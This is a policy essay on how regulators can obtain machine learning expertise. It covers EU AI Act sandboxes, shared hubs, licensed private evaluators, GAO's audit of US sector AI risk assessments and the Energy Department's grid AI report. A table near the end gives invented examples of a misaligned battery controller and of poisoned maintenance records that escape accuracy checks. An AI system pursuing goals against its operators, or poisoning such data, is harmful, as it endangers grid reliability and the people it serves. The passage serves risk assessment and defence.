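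When Ahern surveyed public plans in June 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, and 16 states had announced no detailed plans. Spain accepted 12 of 44 applicants, including a credit-risk tool and a cybersecurity system for data flows in electricity distribution. The low number could reflect a shortage of capable staff, but this was a pilot and the organizers were also choosing for variety. A lack of experience with sandboxes doesn't explain the delays well, since half of the 16 states without detailed plans had already run one for financial technology. The 2026 law has since postponed the deadline for opening a sandbox by a year, to August 2, 2027.

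A poorly staffed sandbox could do some harm. A company leaves with a report on what it did and learned, and the authorities must take that report "positively into account" when they later assess the system. If the sandbox's staff failed to notice that a test was weak, the next official may be less inclined to check it after reading their report. Ahern also expects some companies to shop around for the least demanding sandbox. Those that most need expert scrutiny might then go to the country with the weakest team.

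### Can a few specialists cover a whole sector?

The most practical objection is that no regulator will hire enough specialists to review every system. Suppose the regulator in the example above has three specialists, who can each review 20 systems a year. If they pick 60 of the 1,000 systems at random, about 57 unsafe systems will pass instead of 60, which hardly justifies the cost of three salaries.

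But harm is seldom spread evenly. Suppose that 60 systems account for 80% of the damage that failures could do, and that unsafe systems are as common among them as elsewhere. If the specialists review those 60, the expected damage from unsafe systems that pass falls by 60%, because

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.24, compared with 0.60 before.

A small team can therefore be worth having, provided somebody can pick the right 60. That requires knowing which substations or payment systems matter most, so the specialists' value depends heavily on their colleagues' sector knowledge.

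Caputo suggests that a regulator of the most advanced models could also save work by monitoring similar models as a group and by automating the evaluation of each new system. Both ideas apply to infrastructure to some extent. If 200 water utilities buy the same forecasting model, a regulator could answer many of the questions about all of them with one thorough review, though it would still need to examine each utility's data and pumps separately. Someone also has to check the quality of the automated tests.

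### Knowledge that dates

Another objection is that specialists' knowledge soon goes out of date. Caputo's essay shows how quickly assumptions can change. Several governments had identified the models that needed most oversight by how much computing power went into training them. He warned in 2025 that this could miss models that gained ability in other ways, such as by using more computation to reason when they answer. But he still favors having capable staff, because fixed rules also go out of date and a government with such staff is better able to notice and adjust.

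That reply works only if the staff keep doing technical work. A specialist who spends three years reading compliance reports may end up little better informed than the regulator's lawyers. Staff need systems to test and computers to test them on, and Gardhouse and colleagues find it unclear how even the AI Office will get enough computing power. They also point out that companies do much of their reporting under the Act before a system goes on sale. An accurate report on an agent may become misleading once a customer connects the agent to new tools.

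The objection applies less than it seems to much of what sector regulators oversee. Choosing among 40 versions on the same 12 test days is an old statistical problem, and someone who learned about it 20 years ago can still spot it in a demand forecast or a credit model. Knowledge of how AI agents fail is much newer and will probably go out of date much faster.

### Errors that specialists make

People who know AI but not the industry can also be confidently wrong. Suppose a machine learning specialist compares two models that forecast electricity demand, and recommends the one with an average error of 1.5% over the one with an average error of 2%. A grid engineer might notice that the first model's errors are mostly underestimates on winter evenings, when there is no spare generation, while the second errs mainly on summer nights, when a mistake does little harm. The first model would then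 be more dangerous, even though the specialist measured accuracy correctly.

The AI Act offers only partial protection against this. Article 70's list of required knowledge is broad, but it does not include knowledge of any particular industry. Finland's energy regulator already has that knowledge, while a communications commissioner or a cybersecurity agency may have to get it elsewhere. The gap matters when regulators decide which systems the rules cover. Under the 2026 changes, AI used only to improve efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether a demand forecasting system counts as one depends largely on how the grid behaves when the forecast is wrong, which an engineer can judge better than a machine learning researcher.

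Advocates of in-house expertise mostly accept this point. Ahern wants mixed teams, and none of the three works proposes replacing engineers or lawyers with programmers. Caputo raises a different worry, that a government able to monitor AI closely could abuse that power. The risk seems small for a water regulator that reviews utilities' test plans, but it would grow if a regulator could see personal data or what people ask a chatbot.

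### How many people?

The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice called for the AI Office to have 100 full-time staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for carrying out the Act as a whole. In late 2025 the office reportedly had 125 people, including lawyers, economists and policy analysts, and some worked in units that promote AI. Gardhouse and colleagues compare this with METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, which employs 30 people on a much narrower range of risks. The comparison suggests that the office is short of staff, but it is rough at best, because reviewing a company's tests takes fewer people than running one's own.

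Neither figure applies easily to a sector regulator, which may need to review a few dozen forecasting or credit models rather than test the most capable systems. The advocates are clearer about the skills they want. Caputo asks for staff who can anticipate how the technology will develop and evaluate each step between what a model can do and the harm it might cause. Ahern's teams would also include experts in safety, ethics and law.

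CMS counts about 2,000 bodies with market surveillance duties under the Act, on a broad reading that includes the authorities for every regulated product that might contain AI. Giving each body even three machine learning specialists would take about 6,000 people. The AI Office, which pays less than the UK AI Security Institute for senior technical work, had not yet filled its own 140 posts.

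## The view that expertise can be shared or bought in

If there are too few specialists to give every regulator its own, several regulators could share a team or pay outsiders to do the testing. People who hold this view agree that somebody has to understand the models, but doubt that this person needs to work for the sector regulator.

The case for sharing or buying in expertise is good because many questions recur across industries, such as how many versions of a model the developers tried, or whether a fraud detector still works after customers change their habits. A team that handles these questions every month will get better at answering them, while a regulator with two specialists may face them once a year.

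Regulators' need for specialists also varies over time. Suppose that each of 20 regulators has a 10% chance in any month of facing a case that takes six specialists. If each hired its own team, they would need 120 specialists in total, most of whom would usually have no such case. A shared team of 24 could handle four cases at once, and the chance that more than four regulators need it in the same month is only about 4%. This assumes that the cases arise independently. If someone finds a flaw in a model that all 20 industries buy from one supplier, every regulator will need the team at once, though much of its work for the first regulator could be reused for the other 19.

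### From a question to an answer

Take the invented grid operator again. Its supplier says that the demand model errs badly on 5% of unusually hot or cold days, and the energy regulator, which has no machine learning staff, wants an outside team to check. Several things have to happen:

1. The regulator asks a question that the team can test.
2. The team takes the case ahead of its other work.
3. The team obtains the model and the operator's data.
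4. The team runs the test and explains how far to trust the result.
5. The regulator acts on the result, and somebody is responsible for the decision.

The regulator can easily get the first step wrong by asking only about overall accuracy. The team could then truthfully give a reassuring answer even if the figure that matters is 50%. A better question is how often the model errs on days unlike any in its training data, and by how many megawatts compared with the reserve. Asking it requires someone who knows both how models fail and why reserves matter.

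The test data can also be a problem. A team that tests the model on public weather records will not discover that the operator's own weather feed drops out in storms.

### A common hub for regulators

In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, proposed a shared team for regulators. Its report, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, was commissioned by the government's Office for AI and drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes. Many regulators were at an early stage with AI, and they shared the problems of limited skills, poor coordination and tight resources. Interviewees also found it hard to attract and keep talented people. Existing forums for regulators covered only some of them and lacked secure funding.

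The Turing Institute recommended an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would map risks, look for gaps in the rules, train staff, build shared tools and help regulators share specialists. Regulators would join voluntarily, and the government would fund it. The host would be a politically independent center of excellence in AI, a description that largely fits the institute itself. The interviews are good evidence that regulators wanted help, but weaker evidence that they needed this hub.

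A hub would probably be good at the first step, because its staff could work out with the energy regulator what to ask. Getting the data would be harder. The grid operator has to give information to its regulator, not to the hub, so the regulator would have to obtain the data and have a lawful way to pass them on. The hub would also only advise, so the regulator could still approve the model even if the hub warned that the 5% figure was wrong. If the hub missed the error, each body could blame the other. Small regulators might also struggle to get the hub's help when a central bank wanted the same specialists.

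The government's next steps were looser than this. It proposed a central function to support regulators and asked "key regulators" to publish an account of AI risks and gaps in their own capability by April 30, 2024. The AI Standards Hub, which the Turing Institute leads, pointed out that other regulators had no timetable. Regulators can now use *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* to work out which skills they lack. This could help them decide what to ask for, but a regulator that cannot recognize a weak test may also misjudge how badly it needs someone who can. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, argues that regulators and the central functions supporting them need new powers, more resources and a basis in statute.

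Britain has tried a joint service on a small scale through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct. Its pilot gave companies free, informal advice on products that fell under more than one regulator, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025). The DRCF found that the advice made companies more confident about the UK market, and that the regulators got to know one another and the technology better. The companies were asking about the rules, so the pilot is decent evidence that regulators can agree on a joint answer about the law, but very little evidence that a shared team could test a model for them.

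In the United States, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a university policy group, proposed an AI Service that would help federal agencies with regulation, enforcement, and their own use of AI. The president could create it quickly by executive order, but the next president could abolish it just as quickly.

### A new expert agency

An agency created by Congress would be harder to abolish, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue for one in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They say the government has built up "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other industries to new technology, much as software developers build up "technical debt" by taking shortcuts that make every later change harder. As an example, they cite the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, a restriction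 the government lifted within weeks after informal negotiations. The new agency would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

Unlike an advisory hub, such an agency could have the power to make a developer hand over its model. That would help an energy regulator whose grid operator bought a closed product. But the duties Ramzanali and Lenhart describe mostly concern the technology industry, not the utilities that buy from it. A request about one operator's demand forecasts might wait a long time unless Congress also required the agency to answer other regulators' questions.

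Congress would also have to decide which agency is responsible for what. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, notes that a new agency might have to take over work from existing ones or find ways to collaborate with them. If the new agency took over regulating AI in energy, it would have AI specialists but no grid engineers. If the energy regulator kept that job, each agency might assume that the other had checked the model.

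Many details remain open. In their research agenda, *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask whether a commission or a single director should run a digital regulator, how its work could survive a change of administration, and how to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture is a particular danger when everyone relies on one team, because a company that wins over that team faces no other expert reviewer.

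### Private evaluators with a government license

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubt that government engineers could keep up even if agencies could hire them. They argue in *Regulatory Markets* that public bodies are bad at taking the risks that new testing technology requires. They want the government to set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators.

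A private regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to find behavior that makes accidents more likely. A private regulator of banks might automatically sample their transactions. The government would then audit random transactions to see how much money laundering each private regulator had missed. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and one that failed to achieve the required outcomes could lose its license.

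*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer of advanced models could have a licensed private body certify it and audit it every year. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the model could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored violations, the government could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose the protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But if one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its license would punish many careful companies, so the government might hesitate to do it.

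Ball's plan would do little for most sector regulators. It covers companies that develop software models and leaves out self-driving cars and robots. A certificate might assure an energy regulator that a developer takes care to prevent misuse, but the regulator would still not know whether a forecasting tool built on the model forecasts accurately during a cold spell.

Hadfield and Clark's scheme also covers companies that use AI, so it could include the grid operator. The private evaluator could require access to the model and data as part of its contract. But the operator chooses and pays the evaluator, so if it suspects its model is poor, it has a reason to pick the evaluator least likely to find out. Licensing evaluators prevents this only if the government can tell a strict evaluator from a lax one.

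The government can count car accidents, but power cuts are rarer. In the invented example, the better model causes a failure once in 50 years and the worse one once in five years. An evaluator with ten grid operators as clients would see about two failures a year if they all used the worse model, and one every five years if they all used the better one. The government would notice the difference only after several blackouts.

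Private regulators may also have too few customers. Hadfield and Clark accept that each field must be large enough to support several of them, and that companies must be able to switch between them. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the incentives in such a market, raises the possibility that AI companies would buy up the start-ups meant to regulate them.

FINRA, a private body that oversees US securities brokers, is a partial precedent. In summer 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an equivalent for AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. They also quote the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under these conditions.

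### What the first laws require

Several US legislatures have taken up private evaluation, mostly for the developers of the most advanced models.

| | Must a company hire an evaluator? | What does the evaluator assess? | What does the government receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework, and its internal controls | A redacted report |
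| California law, criteria due by 2028 | No | Risks of AI systems of any kind | An annual report on the evaluator's methods |
| Federal discussion draft | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | Compliance, and whether the safeguards are adequate | The audit report |

In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law to require such audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details before it sends the report to the state, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)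 adds that the audits check companies against their own standards. A utility regulator could learn from such an audit whether a developer had kept its commitments on catastrophic risk, but not whether a model is fit to run a pumping station.

California's law, signed in September 2026, is closer to what a sector regulator needs because it covers AI systems of any kind. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law omits the shield against lawsuits that was Ball's main incentive for companies to join, although a court may take an audit into account. CalMatters' *AB 1405* describes a companion law that creates a register of auditors and forbids them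 to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

Legislators had also considered a shared team. The January version of the bill, in California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to the summary still on GovBuddy, the commission would have kept in touch with state agencies and provided technical expertise. The final law has no such commission, so California will designate private evaluators without giving its own regulators a shared source of advice.

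At the federal level, two members of Congress released a draft bill for comment in June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute, license evaluators. The bill's sponsors call private organizations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The draft would also protect evaluators from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. That might persuade more firms to enter the market, but it would give evaluators one less reason to be careful.

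Rules on payment do not make an evaluator fully independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes METR's investigation of an attack involving OpenAI's models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to a model from the same family as one in the attack, and OpenAI provided it free. The investigators may have been fair, but they relied on the company for an expensive part of their work.

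### Does a regulator need expertise to buy expertise?

Many advocates of outside evaluation accept that the government needs enough expertise to choose an evaluator and judge its work. Hadfield and Clark say governments would need technical expertise to assess the private regulators they license. The federal draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government pay scale.

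In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, about 6.6% of the systems that passed weak tests were unsafe, compared with about 1.7% of those that passed good tests. Suppose that one licensed evaluator uses the weak tests and another the good ones, and that the government's own specialists retest 60 systems passed by each. They should find about four unsafe systems from the weak evaluator and one from the good one. If the retests are reliable, they have only about a 9% chance of finding one or fewer from the weak evaluator. If a specialist can review 20 systems a year, retesting these 120 systems in a year would take six specialists, compared with 50 to review all 1,000. Buying in expertise could therefore greatly reduce hiring, but the government would still need some specialists.

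Those six don't have to work for a sector regulator. Patients rely on doctors whose skill they can't judge, partly because a licensing board has checked it. A central body could check AI evaluators for every industry in the same way. This is a good answer to the claim that every regulator needs a team able to test models.

Licensing evaluators does little to stop a regulator from asking the wrong question. A licensing body can confirm that an evaluator is competent, but it won't know that the evaluator tested the demand model mostly on mild days or never saw the operator's own weather feed. The energy regulator has to notice those gaps. A grid engineer with some training in how models fail might be enough, and the US Department of Energy could draw on national laboratories with both kinds of knowledge. One such person at each regulator would cost much less than a full team, but the case for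 this rests on reasoning about what can go wrong, not on measured results. A regulator with only one such person also loses the ability to buy expertise well when that person leaves.

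## Did the US sector assessments fall short for want of machine learning expertise?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the nine sector risk management agencies 90 days to assess how AI could harm the industries they look after and required them to repeat the assessment every year. In January 2024 the agencies delivered 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), one for each of the 16 sectors and a separate one for election systems. GAO audited all 17 that year and found none complete.

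This is weaker evidence that agencies need machine learning staff than it seems, because most of what the agencies left out was ordinary risk analysis, and the template they worked from had no place for it.

The agencies also had less time than the 90-day deadline suggests. CISA held a workshop for them on November 6 but did not send its template and list of risk categories until December, when at least a third of the time had passed. Most of the agencies consulted industry through sector coordinating councils, which are company-run groups that discuss policy for their sector. Of 18 councils, 17 told GAO that an agency had asked for their views on AI risk. Shortly before the deadline, Mitchell (2024) reported in *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* that CISA had thanked companies for their help in light of the "quick timelines".

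### What GAO found

GAO judged each assessment on the six activities it had drawn from federal guidance. An assessment fully addressed an activity if it covered every element, partly addressed it if it covered at least one, and did not address it if it covered none.

| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | None |
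| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | 17 partly or not at all |
| Identifying ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matching those remedies to the risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

To identify potential risks fully, an agency had to cover threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. Most of the 17 assessments covered everything except likelihood. Only one included it, but it must have lacked something else, since no assessment fully met the requirement. None measured risk in a way that reflected both likelihood and impact, so no agency could soundly rank its sector's AI risks.

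The remedies were often sensible. One assessment suggested testing AI systems, keeping backups and installing a kill switch in case an intruder compromised the AI. Another suggested tracking the sources of a model's data to make sure nobody had tampered with them. But the agencies seldom explained which remedy dealt with which danger. One described the risks of using AI to configure and run networks and said there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable, but didn't name any.

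### Completeness and accuracy

The audit measured completeness, not accuracy, so an agency would have received credit for a likelihood estimate even if it had copied it from a supplier's brochure. The scale is also coarse. An agency that described every threat, vulnerability and impact in detail but omitted likelihood got the same "partly" rating as one that only listed some threats.

GAO did not link its findings to particular sectors or agencies, because the assessments might contain sensitive information. Outsiders therefore can't compare the scores of agencies that had machine learning specialists with those of agencies that had none, which would be the obvious way to answer the question.

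Machine learning researchers worked on the energy assessment but, like the other 16, it did not fully measure the level of risk. So having specialists was not enough. But they faced the same deadline as everyone else, and their assessment may have been better in ways that GAO did not score.

### The template and the deadline

Agencies told GAO that the gaps were due to the short deadline, the rapid change in AI, and the lack of data on how their sectors use it and what goes wrong. GAO added that DHS's guidance was incomplete, and GAO's results best support this last explanation.

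CISA's 2023 template had sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the remedies. It did not include instructions to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or match remedies to risks. Most agencies said they had followed the template. The 17 assessments received 48 of 51 possible "fully" ratings on the three activities it covered properly, and none of 51 on the three it covered badly or not at all.

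If a lack of machine learning expertise had been the main cause, agencies as different as the Department of Defense, which funds a great deal of machine learning research, and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, would probably not have had the same gaps. GAO's audit does not rule out that all nine agencies gave the job to staff who knew little about AI. But even someone with no knowledge of AI could have noticed that the template had no place for likelihood, which one agency included anyway. Likelihood had been part of federal guidance on risk assessment since at least 2012.

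The 90-day deadline explains less of the shortfall. Agencies could not survey an industry or test its models in that time, but they could rate each risk as "rare", "occasional" or "frequent" and give a reason. CISA also did not fix the problem when it had more time. Its August 2024 template was better, since it had agencies match remedies to particular uses of AI and express some of the risk in percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. According to CISA's officials, a DHS framework published that November covered impact but not likelihood.

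An older habit may partly explain why most of the AI assessments covered impact. Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure by the harm its loss would cause, as the Congressional Research Service explains. For years DHS kept a list of the most important sites, which it chose by the deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and damage to national security that losing them would cause. Agencies thus had two decades of practice in estimating how bad an event would be and less reason to estimate how often it would happen.

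The older methods were not very good either. DHS's database of important sites grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one item, while New York entered its subway stations separately. Several states later said they lacked the expertise to model complex infrastructure well enough to estimate the consequences of a failure. These problems had nothing to do with AI, and hiring machine learning researchers would not have solved them.

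### Which gaps could specialists have filled?

Machine learning staff would probably have helped most with matching remedies to risks. Tracking where a model's data come from can reveal tampering but does nothing about model drift, where the data are genuine. A kill switch depends on someone noticing that the AI has failed, so it is little use against a model that keeps producing plausible but wrong numbers. Someone who has built and tested models would see these mismatches quickly, while a generalist might recommend data tracking for every risk that involves data.

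GAO thinks agencies struggled to match remedies to risks partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. This only partly excuses them. An agency needs to know the level of risk to decide how much a remedy is worth, but it can tell that a backup generator helps in a power cut without knowing how often the power fails.

All 17 assessments passed on uses of AI, but that result may make them look better than they were. In GAO's podcast about the audit, *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024), the audit's director, David Hinchman, said agencies had trouble finding specific instances of AI in specific systems. GAO accepted potential uses as well as actual ones, so an agency could pass by describing what AI might do in its sector. A machine learning specialist could help an agency ask companies better questions, such as whether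 a product sold as "smart" contains a learned model. But an agency that only coordinates usually cannot make companies answer.

Likelihood is the hardest case, and the help an agency needs depends on the source of the risk:

- For attacks that use AI, the best evidence comes from people who track criminals and hostile states.
- For attacks on AI systems, cybersecurity staff can judge how easily an intruder could reach the model, and machine learning staff can judge what the intruder could make it do.
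- For failures in design and implementation, somebody has to test the model in unusual conditions, which is machine learning work, and somebody has to know how often those conditions occur in the industry.

Specialists could therefore have improved two of the three kinds of estimate. They would have needed access to companies' models and more than 90 days to do it well.

### What a likelihood estimate needs

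GAO's definition of likelihood covers only whether a threat can exploit a weakness. Taken literally, likelihood could be close to 100% for any weakness that a skilled attacker knows how to use, even if no attacker ever tries. To rank its risks, an agency needs to know how often the harm will occur, for example the number of serious failures per system per year.

The simplest way to find out is to count. Imagine that 500 water utilities have used AI to schedule their pumps for two years, and that the agency has heard of three serious failures. The estimated rate is

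3 ÷ (500 × 2) = 0.3% per utility per year.

Both numbers could be badly wrong. If only 100 utilities use the AI, the rate is 1.5%. If companies also report just one failure in ten, it is 15%. The same three reports are therefore consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 50, even before allowing for chance. A survey of utilities and a legal duty to report failures would narrow that range a lot, but a machine learning specialist could do little to help.

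An agency that has heard of no failures faces a similar problem. If all 500 utilities reported honestly and nothing went wrong in two years, the true annual rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a rate that high has about a 5% chance of producing a clean record. That rate would mean one or two serious failures a year across the 500 utilities. Having no known incidents is therefore a poor reason to leave likelihood blank, and an even worse reason to rate it "low".

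Reports of near misses would provide more data. If a utility's staff catch nine bad outputs out of ten, an agency that collects near misses as well as failures gets ten times as many cases. But companies have little reason to volunteer this information, especially to a body that also regulates them. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database show what kinds of failure occur, but they rely heavily on news reports, which rarely cover incidents like a pump that ran at the wrong time and harmed nobody. The collections also do not count the systems that worked.

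In January 2024, agencies could also have used the failure records of older automated equipment. According to DHS's summary of the assessments, as GAO describes it, most sectors had adopted AI mainly to support functions that were already partly automated. An agency could have started from those records and asked whether the AI was likely to do better or worse. The answer would have been rough and would have missed failures peculiar to learned models, but it would have given the agency an initial figure to debate.

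Where there are too few failures to count, analysts can break an event into steps and estimate each one. Take an attack in which an intruder corrupts a model that controls chemical dosing at a waterworks. The numbers here are invented:

| Step | Chance | Who can best estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attempts it in a given year | 20% | Intelligence and law enforcement staff |
| The intruder reaches the model | 20% | Cybersecurity staff |
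| The corrupted model gives dangerous instructions | 25% | Machine learning staff |
| Alarms and operators fail to stop them | 10% | Water engineers |

Multiplying the four percentages gives 0.1%, or one such attack in 1,000 years at a given waterworks. Each percentage after the first has to be the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened, because an intruder who can corrupt the model may also be able to silence the alarms.

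The result is very uncertain. If each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 81 when all the errors point the same way. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and a typical error is nearer to a factor of nine. The result may still be good enough for a ranking. Risks of one in ten and one in 1,000 a year differ by a factor of 100, so if the harms are similar, an agency can be fairly confident about which deserves attention first. It can't separate risks of one in 500 and one in 1,000 this way, and should not claim to.

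In this example, the machine learning staff supply one of the four numbers. An agency without them could ask an outside expert for that number, or try a wide range of values and see whether the ranking changes. If dosing attacks rank near the top even when the third step is set at only 5%, the lack of a specialist hardly affects the ranking. If that number can move the attack from the top of the list to the bottom, the agency knows it should pay someone to test the third step.

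### Expert ratings and 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on a late 2025 survey of 272 experts. Over three anonymous rounds, the experts judged the severity and probability of 24 kinds of AI risk and rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, from one to five. Anonymity reduces the influence of well-known experts, and repeated rounds let people correct their earlier answers.

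The survey shows that a few hundred experts can judge probabilities for the whole field, but its results are too general for a sector agency. For finance, the median rating was five out of five, "extremely vulnerable", on 17 of the 24 risks. A bank supervisor can't tell from these ratings which of the 17 to examine first. The sectors are also too broad, because utilities share a category with shops and transport companies.

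Hung and colleagues compared these ratings with 684 federal documents on AI, including bills that never became law, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. For each document, they recorded which sectors and risks it mentioned, and whether it described actual measures or gave the subject at most a few sentences. Finance had the largest gap between how vulnerable the experts thought it was and how often the documents mentioned it. Only 20% of the documents that discuss fraud and manipulation mention finance. Detail was generally scarce. Of the 261 documents that mention AI's lack of capability or robustness, 27% covered it well. This category includes the failures that take the most machine learning expertise to assess.

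The finding on finance is easy to overinterpret because the collection mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, and finance has many of them. Rules on model risk that cover every kind of model, for example, might not appear in it. Hung and colleagues say a large gap is a reason to look closer, not proof that a sector lacks oversight. They also counted a minor bill and a major executive order equally, and relied on a language model to classify the documents.

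The study suggests that officials may have written briefly because they were cautious about the limits of their technical expertise, wanted flexible rules, or were trying not to duplicate existing ones. It did not test these explanations against each other, so it adds little to the case that missing expertise was to blame.

### After the audit

GAO recommended that DHS quickly correct its guidance and share it with every sector agency. DHS agreed and promised the remaining guidance by March 31, 2025. But the second round of assessments was due at the end of January, so the agencies would have had to write them with a template that GAO had already found incomplete.

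President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, days before that deadline. It is unclear whether any agency finished its second assessment. GAO's follow-up on the recommendation does not record one.

A separate order in March 2025, Executive Order 14239, then called for a review of all federal policy on critical infrastructure. The order affected more than AI. Under a presidential memorandum of April 2024, the sector agencies were also supposed to write general risk assessments for their industries, and CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* mentions guidance that CISA had already given them for these assessments. DHS has told GAO that it paused work under the memorandum and that nobody can develop sector risk assessments until the review ends.

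By July 2026 the 180-day review was months overdue and DHS was still waiting for it to finish. The national strategy that the same order called for had come out in June as the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026). GAO lists its recommendation as open. The guidance mainly lacks an instruction to estimate likelihood, but the target date is March 31, 2027, two years later than DHS first promised. Even then, DHS says only that CISA will return to the subject with the agencies "as appropriate".

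The agencies have since lost some of the support they relied on in 2024. The administration ended the formal arrangements for consulting companies in 2025, and DHS did not propose a replacement until July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). CISA, which wrote the template, is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has begun a yearlong review of what it can do (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). It is also absent from the White House's new AI task force, which could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure companies, according to experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026).

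CISA is still working on risk assessment. In a memo of November 2, 2026, its acting director made it a priority to understand how a failure in one kind of infrastructure could spread to others, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. That work would help the agencies assess the impact of AI risks, which was already the strongest part of their assessments. To assess likelihood, they would still need to know which companies use AI, for what, and how often it fails. Hinchman said in 2024 that they were only starting to keep such records.

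## Energy and water: what difference did machine learning researchers make?

GAO's audit gave no scores by sector, but comparing what two agencies have published is a rough test of what machine learning specialists contribute. The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and machine learning researchers from one of them helped write its summary of AI risks. Much of what the EPA tells water utilities about AI comes from other agencies. The energy department's work on AI is better, but the researchers may not be the reason, because the two agencies also differ in funding, legal power and the kind of companies they deal with.

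### The energy assessment

In April 2024 the Department of Energy published *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*, which it wrote with machine learning researchers and engineers from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The report lists ten uses of AI and four categories of risk. Three match CISA's, and the fourth is tampering with the software supply chain. A utility that builds a forecasting tool usually starts from other people's code, and sometimes from a model someone else trained, so an intruder can corrupt the code or model before it reaches the utility.

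The specialists' influence is clearest in the treatment of accidental failures. A generalist might write that AI can be unreliable. The department distinguished bias, extrapolation and misalignment, and it discussed poisoned data as a form of attack. Each has its own cause, so a regulator would need a different test to find it. The examples and tests below are invented:

| Failure | Example | A test that might reveal it |
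|---|---|---|
| Bias: the training data represent some cases poorly | A fault detector learned mostly from city power lines and misses faults on rural ones | Compare its error rates on city and rural lines |
| Extrapolation: the model meets conditions outside its training data | A demand model faces a record heatwave | Retrain it without the hottest days, then have it forecast them |
| Misalignment: the model pursues a goal that differs from what its operators want | A battery controller told to maximize revenue sells its last stored power just before the evening peak | Simulate days on which revenue and reliability conflict |
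| Poisoned data: an attacker alters what the model learns from | Someone marks failing transformers as healthy in the maintenance records | Check a sample of the records against physical inspections |

Poisoning shows why the distinctions matter. Suppose a utility trains a model on 10,000 transformer records, and an attacker relabels 20 that share one warning sign, such as a certain gas in the oil. The model learns that the gas is harmless. Even if it misses every failure of that kind, its accuracy falls by only about 0.2 percentage points. If the utility tests the model on records from the same archive, the accuracy may not fall at all, because the model's wrong answers will match the false labels. An official who looked only at the accuracy figure would find nothing odd.

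The department was right to call its work an initial survey. The summary explains how a model can fail, but not how often utilities' models fail or which of the ten uses is the most dangerous. Officials promised an updated assessment by the end of 2024 in the department's announcement of the summary, *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). The department does not seem to have published one, before or after President Trump revoked the executive order.

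### Which kind of AI?

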